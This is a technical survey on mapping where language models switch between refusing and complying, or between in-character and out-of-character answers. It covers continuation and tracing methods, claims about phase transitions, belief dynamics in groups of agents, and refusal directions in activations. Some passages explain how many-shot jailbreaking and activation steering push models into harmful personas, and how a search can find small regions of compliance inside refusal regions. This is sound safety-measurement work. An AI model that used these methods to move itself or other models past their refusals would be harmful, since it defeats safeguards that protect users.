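A behavioral boundary is defined by one equation in thousands of unknowns. Its solutions form a hypersurface, a set with one dimension fewer than the space around it, so "the next point along the boundary" has no meaning. The boundary becomes a curve only within a two-dimensional slice of that space.

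A fold also means less in a slice than in the plate. In the plate, the voltage is a special quantity, and the plate snaps from one state to another when the voltage passes the fold. In a slice, a fold is only a place where the boundary runs parallel to the $s$ axis, and rotating the axes moves it to another point of the same curve. The model doesn't snap between states there, and the boundary is no more or less stable than elsewhere.

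The word "bifurcation" needs a new meaning as well. In a slice it can describe a point where pieces of the boundary meet, split or appear as the slice moves. Let $r$ be the position of the slice in a third direction, and suppose that

$$g = r - s^2 - t^2.$$

For negative $r$ the model answers everywhere in the slice. At $r = 0$ a single boundary point appears, and for positive $r$ it grows into a circle of radius $\sqrt{r}$, inside which the model refuses. With $g = s^2 - t^2 - r$ and positive $r$, the model refuses in two areas, on the left and right, and answers in the strip between them. As $r$ decreases, the two areas touch at $r = 0$ and merge when $r$ becomes negative.

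The full boundary is smooth in both examples, a bowl in one and a saddle in the other. The sudden change comes from how the slice cuts through it. At the point where the change happens, $g$, $g_s$ and $g_t$ are all zero. These are three conditions on two coordinates, so a slice chosen at random will almost never contain such a point, but a slice that moves through the boundary can easily pass over several.

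Points where two branches cross matter for tracing because the corrector's determinant vanishes there. The tangent, which the program gets by rotating the gradient, reverses direction as the program passes through the crossing, so a tangent that suddenly points backward is a sign that another branch is nearby.

In many dimensions it can be more useful to look for the nearest boundary point than to trace anything. If $g$ were a straight-line function of the input, the distance from an input $x$ to the boundary would be

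$$d = \frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}.$$

With log-odds of 10 and a gradient of length 4, the estimated distance is 2.5 units. Fisher and Hiskens repeat this kind of estimate, updating the gradient each time, until they reach the boundary. For sets of 38, 76 and 86 grid settings, the search took 14, 31 and 39 iterations. The points it found appear to be the nearest on the boundary, but the method guarantees this only when the search starts close enough to the boundary. Starting the same search from a prompt would estimate the prompt's distance to the boundary, which a pass rate does not measure. The boundary point it found would nearly always be an off-vocabulary input.

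### Continuation on a language model

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) is the closest work on an actual language model, though it does not study a refusal boundary. Jones fed the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct back into the model. At each step, the next input vector was the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model had just predicted. The prompt stayed fixed and each new vector replaced the last, so the input never grew longer.

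Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector added to the residual stream. At some settings the loop repeats a short text such as "is it" forever, and at others it behaves chaotically. Jones solved for the repeating cycles with Newton's method and used continuation to trace the curves where a cycle disappears or doubles its period. At one temperature, the "is it" cycle merges with an unstable cycle at a steering strength of 0.0628, and both vanish in a fold.

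Jones used the model's derivatives near four other folds to predict how many steps the output would linger where a loop had just disappeared. The predictions were within one pass of the loop in 42 of 48 cases. A transformer is therefore smooth enough for these methods to give accurate results, at least at this size. However, this is the classical use of the methods, with 896 equations for the 896 numbers of the repeating vector, and ordinary replies don't come from such a loop.

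The work also gives a sense of how much precision tracing needs. Jones used 64-bit numbers for the main maps and the fold curves. Slopes computed directly from the network agreed with each other to about 13 digits, while slopes estimated from pairs of nearby points were more than ten thousand times less accurate. Shortening the step between those points below about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ made the estimates worse, because rounding error dominated. In the 16-bit format that most people use to run language models, rounding error would dominate at far longer steps.

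Other research applies continuation to the weights. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025) uses a pseudo-arclength method to train neural networks, following the best weights as the task changes from an easy version to the real one. Its inputs are training data, so it doesn't map behavior either.

### Tracing without gradients

If $g$ is measured from finished replies, a backward pass cannot compute its slope. One alternative is to divide the slice into small triangles and measure $g$ at their corners. If $g$ has different signs at a triangle's corners, the boundary enters through one edge and leaves through another. If $g$ is 0.4 at one end of an edge and −0.1 at the other, linear interpolation places the estimated crossing 80% of the way from the first end to the second.

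The program then moves to the triangle on the other side of the exit edge. It already has the values at two corners, so it needs only one new measurement. This method is called simplicial, or piecewise-linear, continuation. It follows the boundary around folds without special handling and needs no slopes or Newton steps. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) describes such methods as more general than predictor-corrector ones, but says they tend to do worse where both apply.

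Noise can't break the line this method traces, as long as the method measures each corner only once and stores the result, because any assignment of plus and minus signs to the corners gives a connected line. But if the triangles are much smaller than the noise in the boundary's position, the line becomes ragged and small false loops appear.

Raze and colleagues developed a different method for laboratory experiments. It draws a small ellipse around the current point and moves along it until the measured quantity reaches its target. The curve meets the ellipse in two places, one behind and one ahead, and the point ahead becomes the center of the next ellipse. This method traced the sharp peak of their circuit, where the version based on estimated slopes had worked poorly. In a slice of prompts, one could similarly bisect along a circle to find the angle at which the model switches from refusing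 to answering.

Both approaches work best if $g$ passes through zero. If the only data are labels on replies at temperature zero, $g$ jumps from one value to another and may never equal zero. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, treat this as a classification problem. They fit a smooth dividing surface to the labeled points, choose new test points spread out along it, and refit. On simulations with jumps, this generally did better than methods that try to reconstruct $g$ itself. They assume that the same input always gets the same label, so their method would need changes to work on sampled replies.

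### Tracing through noise

Random replies make the corrector unreliable, because Newton's method uses noisy values of $g$ as if they were exact. In *Adaptive stochastic continuation with a modified lifting procedure applied to complex systems*, Willers, Thiele and colleagues (2020) replace the Newton steps with a linear fit. They evaluate the noisy function at 10 to 50 points along the perpendicular line, fit a straight line to the values, and take the point where the fitted line crosses zero.

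In one example, from a model of a magnet, they took a predictor step of 0.1 and evaluated 20 points within 0.05 of the prediction. Each value was an average over 39 simulations. The points scattered around the fitted line by 0.0037, measured along the search direction. With only two simulations per value, the scatter was 0.0216. Their program adjusts the number of simulations during the run, increasing it with the square of the excess error. It also widens the search range if the zero falls outside it, and shortens the step if that isn't enough.

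The same idea would work with refusal rates. One could fit an S-shaped curve to the replies instead of a straight line, which would give both the boundary's position and the transition width at every point along it.

The method is less reliable where the fitted line is nearly flat, because a small error in height then becomes a large error in position. In the systems that Willers and colleagues studied, this happens near bifurcations, where the simulations take longer and longer to settle. Their program then runs longer simulations, and if that fails, it takes one blind step in the previous direction. Replies to a prompt have no settling time, so where the refusal rate changes slowly across the boundary, the only remedy is to collect more replies.

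### Pieces that a tracer misses

A tracer follows only the piece of the boundary it starts on. If the slice also contains a small island of compliance inside the refusal region, the tracer can complete its curve without coming near that island. This may be the method's most serious weakness for safety work, because such islands are what a developer would most like to find.

Only a search away from the known boundary can find islands. Hitting an island with 95% probability takes 299 random points if it covers 1% of the slice, and about 3,000 if it covers 0.1%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) chooses its next test point completely at random with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks a point where the current estimate is close to the boundary or very uncertain. A tracer could use the same mixture, starting a new curve whenever a random point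 has an unexpected sign.

### Comparing costs

The main competitor to tracing is a plain grid. A grid of 100 by 100 points with 50 replies at each takes 500,000 replies. A tracer that finds 200 points of the curve, with three evaluations of 50 replies for each, takes 30,000. These are the totals for several ways of mapping one slice, if the boundary crosses it roughly once:

| Method | Replies |
|---|---|
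| Full grid, 50 replies per point | 500,000 |
| Full grid, 5 replies per point and 45 more near the boundary | about 150,000 |
| 200 curve points, three evaluations each | 30,000 |
| Triangles along the boundary, as fine as the grid | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Coarse grid of 20 by 20, 10 replies per point | 4,000 |

Comparing 500,000 replies with 30,000 overstates the tracer's advantage, because most grid points are far from the boundary and need only a few replies to show which side they are on. If the transition takes up 22% of the slice, concentrating replies there reduces the grid's total to about 150,000. A grid also finds separate pieces of the boundary, and all its points can run at the same time, while a tracer has to finish each step before starting the next.

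Three evaluations per curve point may also be too few. Willers and colleagues use 10 to 50. At 50 replies per evaluation, 200 points would then take 100,000 to 500,000 replies, and continuation would lose most of its advantage.

The points are also too close together. If the boundary is one unit long, 200 points are 0.005 apart. At a slope of 5, 150 replies per point locate each one only to within about 0.008. This error is larger than the spacing, so neighboring points give almost no information about the curve's direction. Spending the same 30,000 replies on 20 points would give each one 1,500 replies and an error of 0.0026, with a spacing of 0.05. The direction from one point to the next would then be accurate to within about 4 degrees. Using fewer points with more replies each is better unless the boundary has fine bends.

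I would start with the coarse grid, which takes few evaluations and shows most pieces wider than about a twentieth of the slice, and then trace each piece. When $g$ is a log-odds value from a single run, the full grid takes only 10,000 runs, so tracing is hardly worthwhile in two dimensions. In three dimensions, a grid of the same fineness needs a million points, while tracing one curve of 200 points in each of 100 parallel slices, again with three evaluations per point, would need 60,000 evaluations.

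## Boundaries under two controls, and the meaning of "phase"

If a short formula gives a boundary's position, there is no need to trace it point by point. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such a formula for language models that take on a persona. They varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. They described the regions on their maps as phases. Other researchers use the word for agents that lose track of a task, for repetitive text and for groups of agents that reach agreement, but in physics it has a much stricter meaning.

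### Examples and steering

The main experiments covered five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say each one. Models rarely answer in character on their own, but they start to if the prompt begins with enough questions already answered that way. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers, relies on the same effect.

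Bigelow and colleagues put $N$ answered questions in the prompt, with $N$ between 0 and 128. To build a steering vector, they subtracted the average activations for out-of-character answers from those for in-character ones. They multiplied this vector by a strength $m$ and added the result at one layer (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). For each combination of $N$ and $m$, they averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random prompts.

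Their formula starts from Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be the persona, $c'$ its absence and $x$ the examples. Then

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's inclination before it sees any examples. Call it $b$, which is negative for a persona that the model avoids. The second term is the evidence from the examples. An ideal reasoner would give each example the same weight, but language models gain less from later ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the $n$th example adds $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The total for $N$ examples is approximately

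$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

For steering, they assume that the log-odds depend on a weighted sum of the activations. Adding $m$ times the steering vector then changes the log-odds by $am$, whatever the prompt. Together these give the behavior function

$$g(N,m) = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The probability of an in-character answer is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. (The paper reverses the sign inside this function partway through its derivation. Here positive log-odds always favor the persona.) Setting $g$ to zero gives the boundary:

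$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $am+b$ is already positive, the model prefers the persona without any examples.

Consider the invented values $a=1$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The log-odds are then $m-4+\sqrt{N}$, so the boundary is at 16 examples without steering and at 9 with a strength of 1. The table shows how many examples each probability requires:

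| Steering strength $m$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for 10% | 7.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Examples for 50% | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Examples for 90% | 51.8 | 38.4 | 27.0 |

Steering strength can vary continuously, but the number of examples must be a whole number, so a crossing at 12.3 would mean the model leans away from the persona at 12 examples and toward it at 13. With $a$ and $\gamma$ positive, $N^*$ always falls as $m$ rises, so this boundary has no folds. It is a straight line when plotted against $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$.

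### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for probabilities and was 0.97 for crossover points. The crossover correlation was also 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, but 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability correlation was again 0.98, although that model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The formula also worked on a task with three possible answers, in which examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It did less well on traits the model already favored (0.87).

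These figures are easier to achieve than they look. Much of each map is a plateau where the probability is close to 1, so any formula that gets the plateau right will have a high correlation. The correlation for crossover points is a better test, but it would be perfect even if every prediction were double the measured value. Most of the strengths left out of the fit also lay between strengths included in it.

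The boundary is where the average over 100 prompts reaches one half, so individual prompts could switch well before or after it. Any two influences that add up in the log-odds would produce the same formula, so the good fit doesn't show that the model reasons by Bayes' rule.

The formula fails when steering is too strong. For Llama-3.1-8B it held for strengths between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilistic personas. At much larger strengths the probability of an in-character answer drifted to 50%, even with many examples, where the formula would predict nearly 0% or 100%. A program that searches for $g=0$ could wrongly report a boundary there. The model may have become incoherent, or it may be answering "Yes" to everything, which would give 50% because "Yes" is the in-character answer to half of the questions. Reading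 some of the replies would show which happened.

Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may not represent the persona as a direction in its activations, or that their method failed to find the direction. In the models where steering worked, it usually worked at only one or a few layers. The constant $a$ is therefore specific to a vector and a layer, and someone who steers at another layer would have to measure it again.

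### Agents that lose track of a task

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) mapped a different kind of switch, from success to failure on long tasks. In their main task, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers. The two controls are the number of things the agent must track and the number of conditions each subgoal depends on. They tested 16 combinations, with 100 attempts at each. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had 5 things to track and never when it had 20 or more.

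A finer scan at the lowest level of dependency put the boundary for Claude Haiku 4.5 at a size of about 14. The boundary was 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o reached it at a smaller size than GPT-4o mini, although Song and Cai write that stronger models reach it later. In a second task, where agents found their way through locked doors, both controls mattered and the boundary ran diagonally, so a smaller task could have more dependencies before the agent failed.

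The agents kept a written record of the task's state, which Song and Cai compared with the true state. In 71% to 78% of the failed attempts they compared near the boundary, the record became unreliable before the agent made its first invalid move, usually about two steps earlier. A monitor that checks the record could therefore catch the failure before the agent acts on it.

The evidence that the collapse is unusually abrupt is weaker. Song and Cai define a "finite-grid phase transition" as a large enough drop in success between neighboring points on their grid, from above one threshold to below another. Whether a decline meets this definition depends on the grid's spacing. If success fell evenly from 90% at size 10 to 10% at size 20, a grid with only those two sizes would show one drop of 80 points, while a grid with every size from 10 to 20 would show ten drops of 8 points and might have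 no transition.

They also chose the main task partly because success on it drops steeply. In a pilot test, success had to drop by at least 20 points between neighboring levels of dependency for both models, and only one candidate task met all their criteria. The results on that task therefore can't show how common steep drops are.

Success can fall steeply when errors build up step by step, though Song and Cai argue that it would decline gradually. If a task takes 40 steps and every step must go right, lowering the success rate per step from 99% to 95% lowers the success rate for the whole task from 67% to 13%. A small, smooth change in reliability per step can therefore look like a collapse when the score covers the whole task. Song and Cai say that they use "phase transition" only in an operational sense and claim no transition of the kind physicists study.

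### What physicists mean by a phase transition

A magnet is the standard example. Below a certain temperature, the magnetic moments of its atoms line up, and above it they point in nearly random directions. Temperature is the control parameter, and the average alignment is the order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026) point out in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that a critical point needs a singularity, a place where some quantity jumps, diverges or has a kink, in the limit of an infinitely large system. A rapid change in the order parameter is therefore not enough to establish one. In a finite magnet at any temperature above zero, the average alignment is a ratio of finite sums of smooth terms, so its curve is smooth too, and a singularity can appear only as the number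 of atoms grows without limit. Real magnets have so many atoms that the difference from the infinite limit is invisible.

A sigmoid with a finite slope has no singularity, however steep it looks on a plot. A case for a phase transition would need a measure of size and evidence that the transition width shrinks toward zero as that size grows. The persona formula gives no such evidence if size is the number of examples, $N$. The probability rises from 10% to 90% over the same range of steering strengths, $4.39/a$, at any $N$, so adding examples moves the boundary without making it sharper.

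Model size is an awkward substitute for the size of a physical system. Janiak and colleagues measured sharper jumps in larger models, but a 7-billion-parameter model isn't a bigger piece of the same material as a 1-billion-parameter model. Developers train the two separately, often with different depths, and nobody can say what the limit of infinite model size would be.

### Temperature

Sampling temperature seems a natural place to look for a real phase transition, but it can't produce one in a simple choice between two answers. Temperature $T$ divides the log-odds:

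$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

Dividing $g$ by a positive $T$ doesn't change its sign, so the boundary doesn't move. Only the transition width changes, in proportion to $T$. At $T=0$ the curve becomes a jump.

Long texts are different because their length can serve as the system's size. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2026, first posted in 2024), Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima generated texts with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which repeated itself at low temperatures and produced nonsense at high ones. They labeled the words by part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position correlated with a proper noun farther on.

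At $T=0.4$ this correlation leveled off above zero, so even distant words remained related. At $T=1$ it fell slowly, roughly as distance to the power −0.2. At $T=1.6$ it fell much faster. Nakaishi and colleagues then added up the correlations $C(t,t')$ between all pairs of positions and divided by the text's length $N$:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,t'} C(t,t').$$

Below a temperature of about 1, $\tau$ kept growing in proportion to $N$, while above it $\tau$ leveled off. In an infinitely long text, $\tau$ would therefore be infinite below that temperature and finite above it, which is a singularity. Arnold and colleagues had also found temperatures at which a model's outputs change quickly, but the dependence on length is much stronger evidence of a singularity. Larger models and models trained on other languages gave similar results. The effect was absent at the start of training and appeared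 after about 100 steps.

Kühn and Rosenow show that correlations can fall as a power of distance, a usual sign of a critical point, without a critical point. They built artificial languages in which a tree of rules generates each text. A topic at the top splits into subtopics, which split again until they produce words. They could calculate the exact probability of every next word, so training errors could not affect the result. They then sampled texts at many temperatures and measured the statistical dependence between words at different distances. It always fell roughly as a power of distance, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature. They found no sign of a plateau at low temperatures or of an exponential decline at high ones.

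This follows from the tree structure. In a simplified version with two symbols, each step along the branches multiplies the correlation between two words by a factor $q$ below 1. Doubling the distance between the words in the text adds only about two steps along the tree. With $q=0.9$, each doubling therefore multiplies the correlation by 0.81, which gives a power law without tuning the temperature to a special value.

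Kühn and Rosenow say that their result doesn't rule out a phase transition in trained models, and it doesn't refute the main evidence from Nakaishi and colleagues. That evidence includes a plateau at low temperature, which the artificial languages didn't have. But growth in $\tau$ is weaker evidence than a plateau, because $\tau$ also grows, as $N^{0.8}$, when correlations fall as distance to the power −0.2. When the text becomes 16 times longer, $\tau$ then grows by a factor of about 9, compared with 16 for a plateau, and distinguishing the two requires precise measurements.

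In the limit of infinitely long text, a strict singularity would also require the context window to grow with the text. A model with a fixed window conditions on only a limited number of earlier tokens. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of appearing, so each repetition eventually breaks off, and the model can no longer condition on it once it has left the window. Very distant words would therefore be uncorrelated at every positive temperature. This matters little in practice, because at low temperature a repetition can outlast any text that people would generate.

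So there is a reasonable case for a transition in the physical sense, but it would be a change in the statistical structure of long texts. Evidence for that transition tells us little about whether a model refuses a request.

### Coexistence and hysteresis

Water and ice can exist side by side at the melting point, which physicists call coexistence. Many such systems also show hysteresis, meaning their state depends on past conditions as well as current ones. For example, very pure water can stay liquid when cooled below its melting point, while ice at the same temperature would stay frozen.

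A model that answers separate prompts can't show hysteresis. With fixed weights and settings, its reply probabilities depend only on the current input, so they are the same at each point on an input path whether the input moves from $A$ to $B$ or back. At a crossing, half the replies may be refusals and half answers. Each reply is a new draw and nothing keeps the model refusing or answering, so this mix only resembles coexistence. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows the effect of memory in an agent with a numerical mood, measuring the gap between the mood's path down and its path back up. Without memory, the gap was zero by construction. It was 4.36 when part of the old mood carried over to the next step, and 21.19 with strong inertia.

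Feedback between agents can also provide the memory. Suppose that a share $x$ of a large group believes a claim, and that in the next round each member believes it with probability

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(8(x-0.5)+h)}},$$

where $h$ is outside pressure to believe. These numbers are made up. The group can settle wherever $F(x)=x$. At $h=0$ there are two stable solutions, with 2% and 98% believing, and an unstable one at 50%. As the pressure slowly rises from a low value, the group stays mostly unconvinced until $h=1.07$, where the lower solution vanishes in a fold and the group jumps to near-total belief. When the pressure falls again, belief persists until $h=-1.07$. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the group's history.

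Each member's response is an ordinary sigmoid. The folds appear because the output of one round becomes the input of the next and the response is steep enough. With a coefficient of 4 or less instead of 8, every $h$ would have one solution and there would be no hysteresis. In a small group, chance can also cause a jump before the fold, as *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) notes for a similar system.

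### Networks of model agents

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested this with 30 agents running on Qwen2.5-3B. Each agent decided whether to accept a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, given how many of its peers accepted it. Near the transition, some runs with the same settings ended in broad acceptance and others in broad rejection. To measure hysteresis, Banerjee and Moghaddas slowly raised the share of agents that always believed the forecast, then lowered it again. Once the group had reached a consensus, it kept that consensus even after the share returned to zero.

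The area between the rising and falling curves was 0.067 for a plausible forecast and 0.252 for an implausible one. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.000 and 0.248. Agents needed more pressure to accept the implausible forecast, but once they had accepted it, they were about as resistant to giving it up as they were with the plausible one.

Part of this memory came from the experiment's design. An agent without the belief chose between "ADOPT" and "DECLINE", while an agent with it chose between "MAINTAIN" and "ABANDON". The prompt therefore indicated each agent's current belief, and the wording may have encouraged the agent to keep it. The experiment also never reached a point where the consensus collapsed, so it shows a lasting lock-in but doesn't locate the second fold.

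Not every group has two stable outcomes. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that the final consensus depended little on the starting opinions and strongly on the topic and the models' biases. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) helps explain why groups differ. Fukushima assigned the starting opinions in groups of 32 agents and let them exchange messages for eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, groups had one stable outcome for some claims about climate and two for others. For one claim with two stable outcomes, groups that started with 62.5% of agents correct usually ended up wrong, while those that started with 87.5% correct nearly always ended up right.

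Fukushima calculated these tipping points from tests of single agents. In a test with eight claims at two settings, he correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether there would be one stable outcome or two. For Llama-3.1-8B, he predicted that the wrong consensus would disappear once agents read fewer than 6.4 messages each on average, but it survived throughout the tested range. Fukushima also distinguishes between a fold and a critical point, since "phase transition" can refer to either, and the change he predicts is a fold.

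In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a critical point. They ran about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, and described each group with two order parameters, net opinion and conviction. Each agent's opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Net opinion is the average of these numbers, and conviction is the average of their squares. Both are near zero in an indifferent group, while a polarized group has a net opinion near zero but high conviction.

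El and colleagues fitted the agents' behavior with a version of the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, and reran the fitted model with different amounts of randomness. The size of the net opinion fluctuated most at one level of randomness, which they took as the critical "social temperature". The real groups were below it, consistent with their tendency to form firm opinions. But they found this peak in fluctuations only in the fitted model, because they never changed the social temperature of the agents themselves. A group of 32 also gives a rounded peak whether or not there is an underlying singularity. Testing for one would require checking whether the peak grows without limit as the groups get larger.

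### Operational uses of the word

For a single model with fixed weights, "phase" is an operational label for a region where one behavior is more likely than another, as in the persona maps and Song and Cai's grids. The label is harmless if the researcher reports how $g$ is defined, where it is zero and how wide the transition is. Hysteresis and multiple stable states have exact meanings for groups of agents, but they come from feedback and can occur without a critical point. Only the temperature studies of long texts test for the singularity that physicists require for a phase transition.

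Physical systems often fluctuate more and take longer to settle as they approach a critical point, and these changes can serve as a warning. A model that answers separate prompts has no state that needs to settle. Its replies do vary most at the boundary, but so does any two-way choice when its probability is one half. A developer who adds examples or steering should therefore measure the log-odds directly instead of waiting for such warning signs.

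## The boundary between refusal and compliance

The persona maps relied on models that could answer only "Yes" or "No". A model that replies freely can also decline part of a request, help after a warning, or offer a safer alternative. The position of the boundary depends on whether the researcher counts these replies as refusal or compliance.

### Replies between refusing and answering

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful requests. The models complied fully 17% of the time, complied partly 4% of the time and failed to comply 77% of the time, and safety filters blocked the other 2%. The paper judged each reply by what it delivered, because some replies announce a refusal and then do the task, and others agree to the task and then don't do it. Among the non-compliant replies, 39% gave substantive help with something safer,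 10% never directly declined the task, and 3% declined only after a lead-in about the request.

The wording of refusals has also changed. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was 0–4%. A score based on the probability of "I'm sorry" would therefore work on GPT-4o and fail on GPT-5.3.

Researchers also classify borderline replies differently. *Let Them Down Easy* (2025) counts replies that give general information without usable details as a type of refusal, though it calls them "partial compliance". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. Such replies may contain no refusal words, so a phrase list would mark them as compliant. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* has a separate "ambiguous" label for replies that only ask the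 user to clarify.

It is better to record the share of replies in each category than to average scores on a graded scale. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates replies from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a reply that scolds the user or shuts the conversation down). A plain refusal already scores 3, and the higher scores measure how emphatic the refusal is, which is weak evidence of how close the model was to answering. An average score of 2 is also ambiguous, since it could come from partial refusals every time or from equal numbers of full answers and plain refusals.

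Ignoring partial replies can change which model looks safest. The biology prompts in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) come in groups of three that share a task but involve increasingly risky targets. For the riskiest targets, 9 of 18 models hedged but still helped, which a yes-or-no refusal rate doesn't measure. Grok 4.20 distinguished the risk levels best, but ranked seventh by how often it refused.

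Partial replies are also the hardest to label consistently. Larsen's two judges agreed on only 39% of the replies that at least one of them called partial, compared with 91% of those that at least one called a refusal.

For a map, the simplest solution is to report two boundaries. Let $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{part}}$ be the shares of full and partial refusals along a path from a refused request to an answered one. The strict and lenient crossings are where

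$$p_{\text{full}}(s) = \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{full}}(s) + p_{\text{part}}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

Suppose that at the strict crossing 50% of replies are full refusals, 40% are partial refusals and 10% are answers. The lenient log-odds of refusal there are $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$. If these log-odds fall by 40 over the whole path, the lenient crossing comes later by 0.055 of the path's length. The transition width on such a path is 0.11, so the choice of definition moves the boundary by half that width.

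### Models' forecasts of their own refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* measured refusals of 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings, at five levels of harm from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5.2 predicted whether they would refuse each request, then replied to it in a fresh conversation. The refusal rate rose from 0.3% at level 3, labeled borderline, to 57% at level 4.

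The study's results suggest that the 57% rate at level 4 arose because the models always refused some requests and always answered others, rather than because their responses to most requests varied. For each model, at most one request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and the study concludes that the transitions are relatively sharp.

The evidence for this is weak because each rate comes from about three replies. Three replies can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so hardly any request could have landed between 40% and 60%. The number of requests with mixed results is more informative. It was 75 of 300 for GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 for the Claude models and 18 for Llama. But each of the three replies answered a different wording of the request, so the mixed results could be due to chance or to the changes in wording.

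The study scored the forecasts with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model forecast, and the false-alarm rate is the share of actual answers that it forecast as refusals. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Rates of 90% and 10% give a $d'$ of 2.56, while rates of 60% and 40% give 0.51. The models' overall $d'$ ranged from 2.4 to 3.5. On requests with mixed results, $d'$ was 40% to 75% lower, and GPT-5.2 fell as low as 0.51.

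Some of this decline is unavoidable. If a request draws two refusals and one answer, a model that makes the same forecast each time can be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right on 66% to 69% of the mixed requests, about as well as it would have done by always forecasting the more common outcome. The Claude models reached 75% to 79%, which suggests they could sometimes predict which wording they would refuse. At least for these models, asking where the boundary lies therefore cannot replace measuring it.

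The ranking of the models also depended on the definition of refusal. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2's forecasts were right 88.9% of the time and Llama's 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at 79.7% because Llama rarely refuses partially.

### Refusal directions

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses. Researchers usually compute such a direction the same way as the persona vectors, but using prompts the model should refuse and harmless prompts. Steering far enough along it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

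Later work found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed eleven for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using different reasons to refuse, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 (53° to 66° apart). Yet steering along any of them made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgments or disclaimers.

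Joad and colleagues conclude that the eleven directions act as a single control. Their main comparison overstates the similarity because it used strengths at which the models refused nearly everything. Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones along every direction, so any two directions would look alike. At lower strengths, the directions unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually but followed the same trade-off.

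A single flat boundary would explain much of this. Suppose that the boundary at some layer is a plane at distance $d$ from the current activation, and that $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to it. A push along another unit vector $r$ reaches the plane after a distance of

$$\frac{d}{n \cdot r}.$$

A push in a direction 60° away from $n$ must be twice as long as a push along $n$ to cross the boundary, but it can still cross it. Eleven different directions can therefore cross the same boundary. They could also cross several boundaries that meet at corners. It would be hard to distinguish these cases with a steering test, because a long enough push crosses all of the boundaries.

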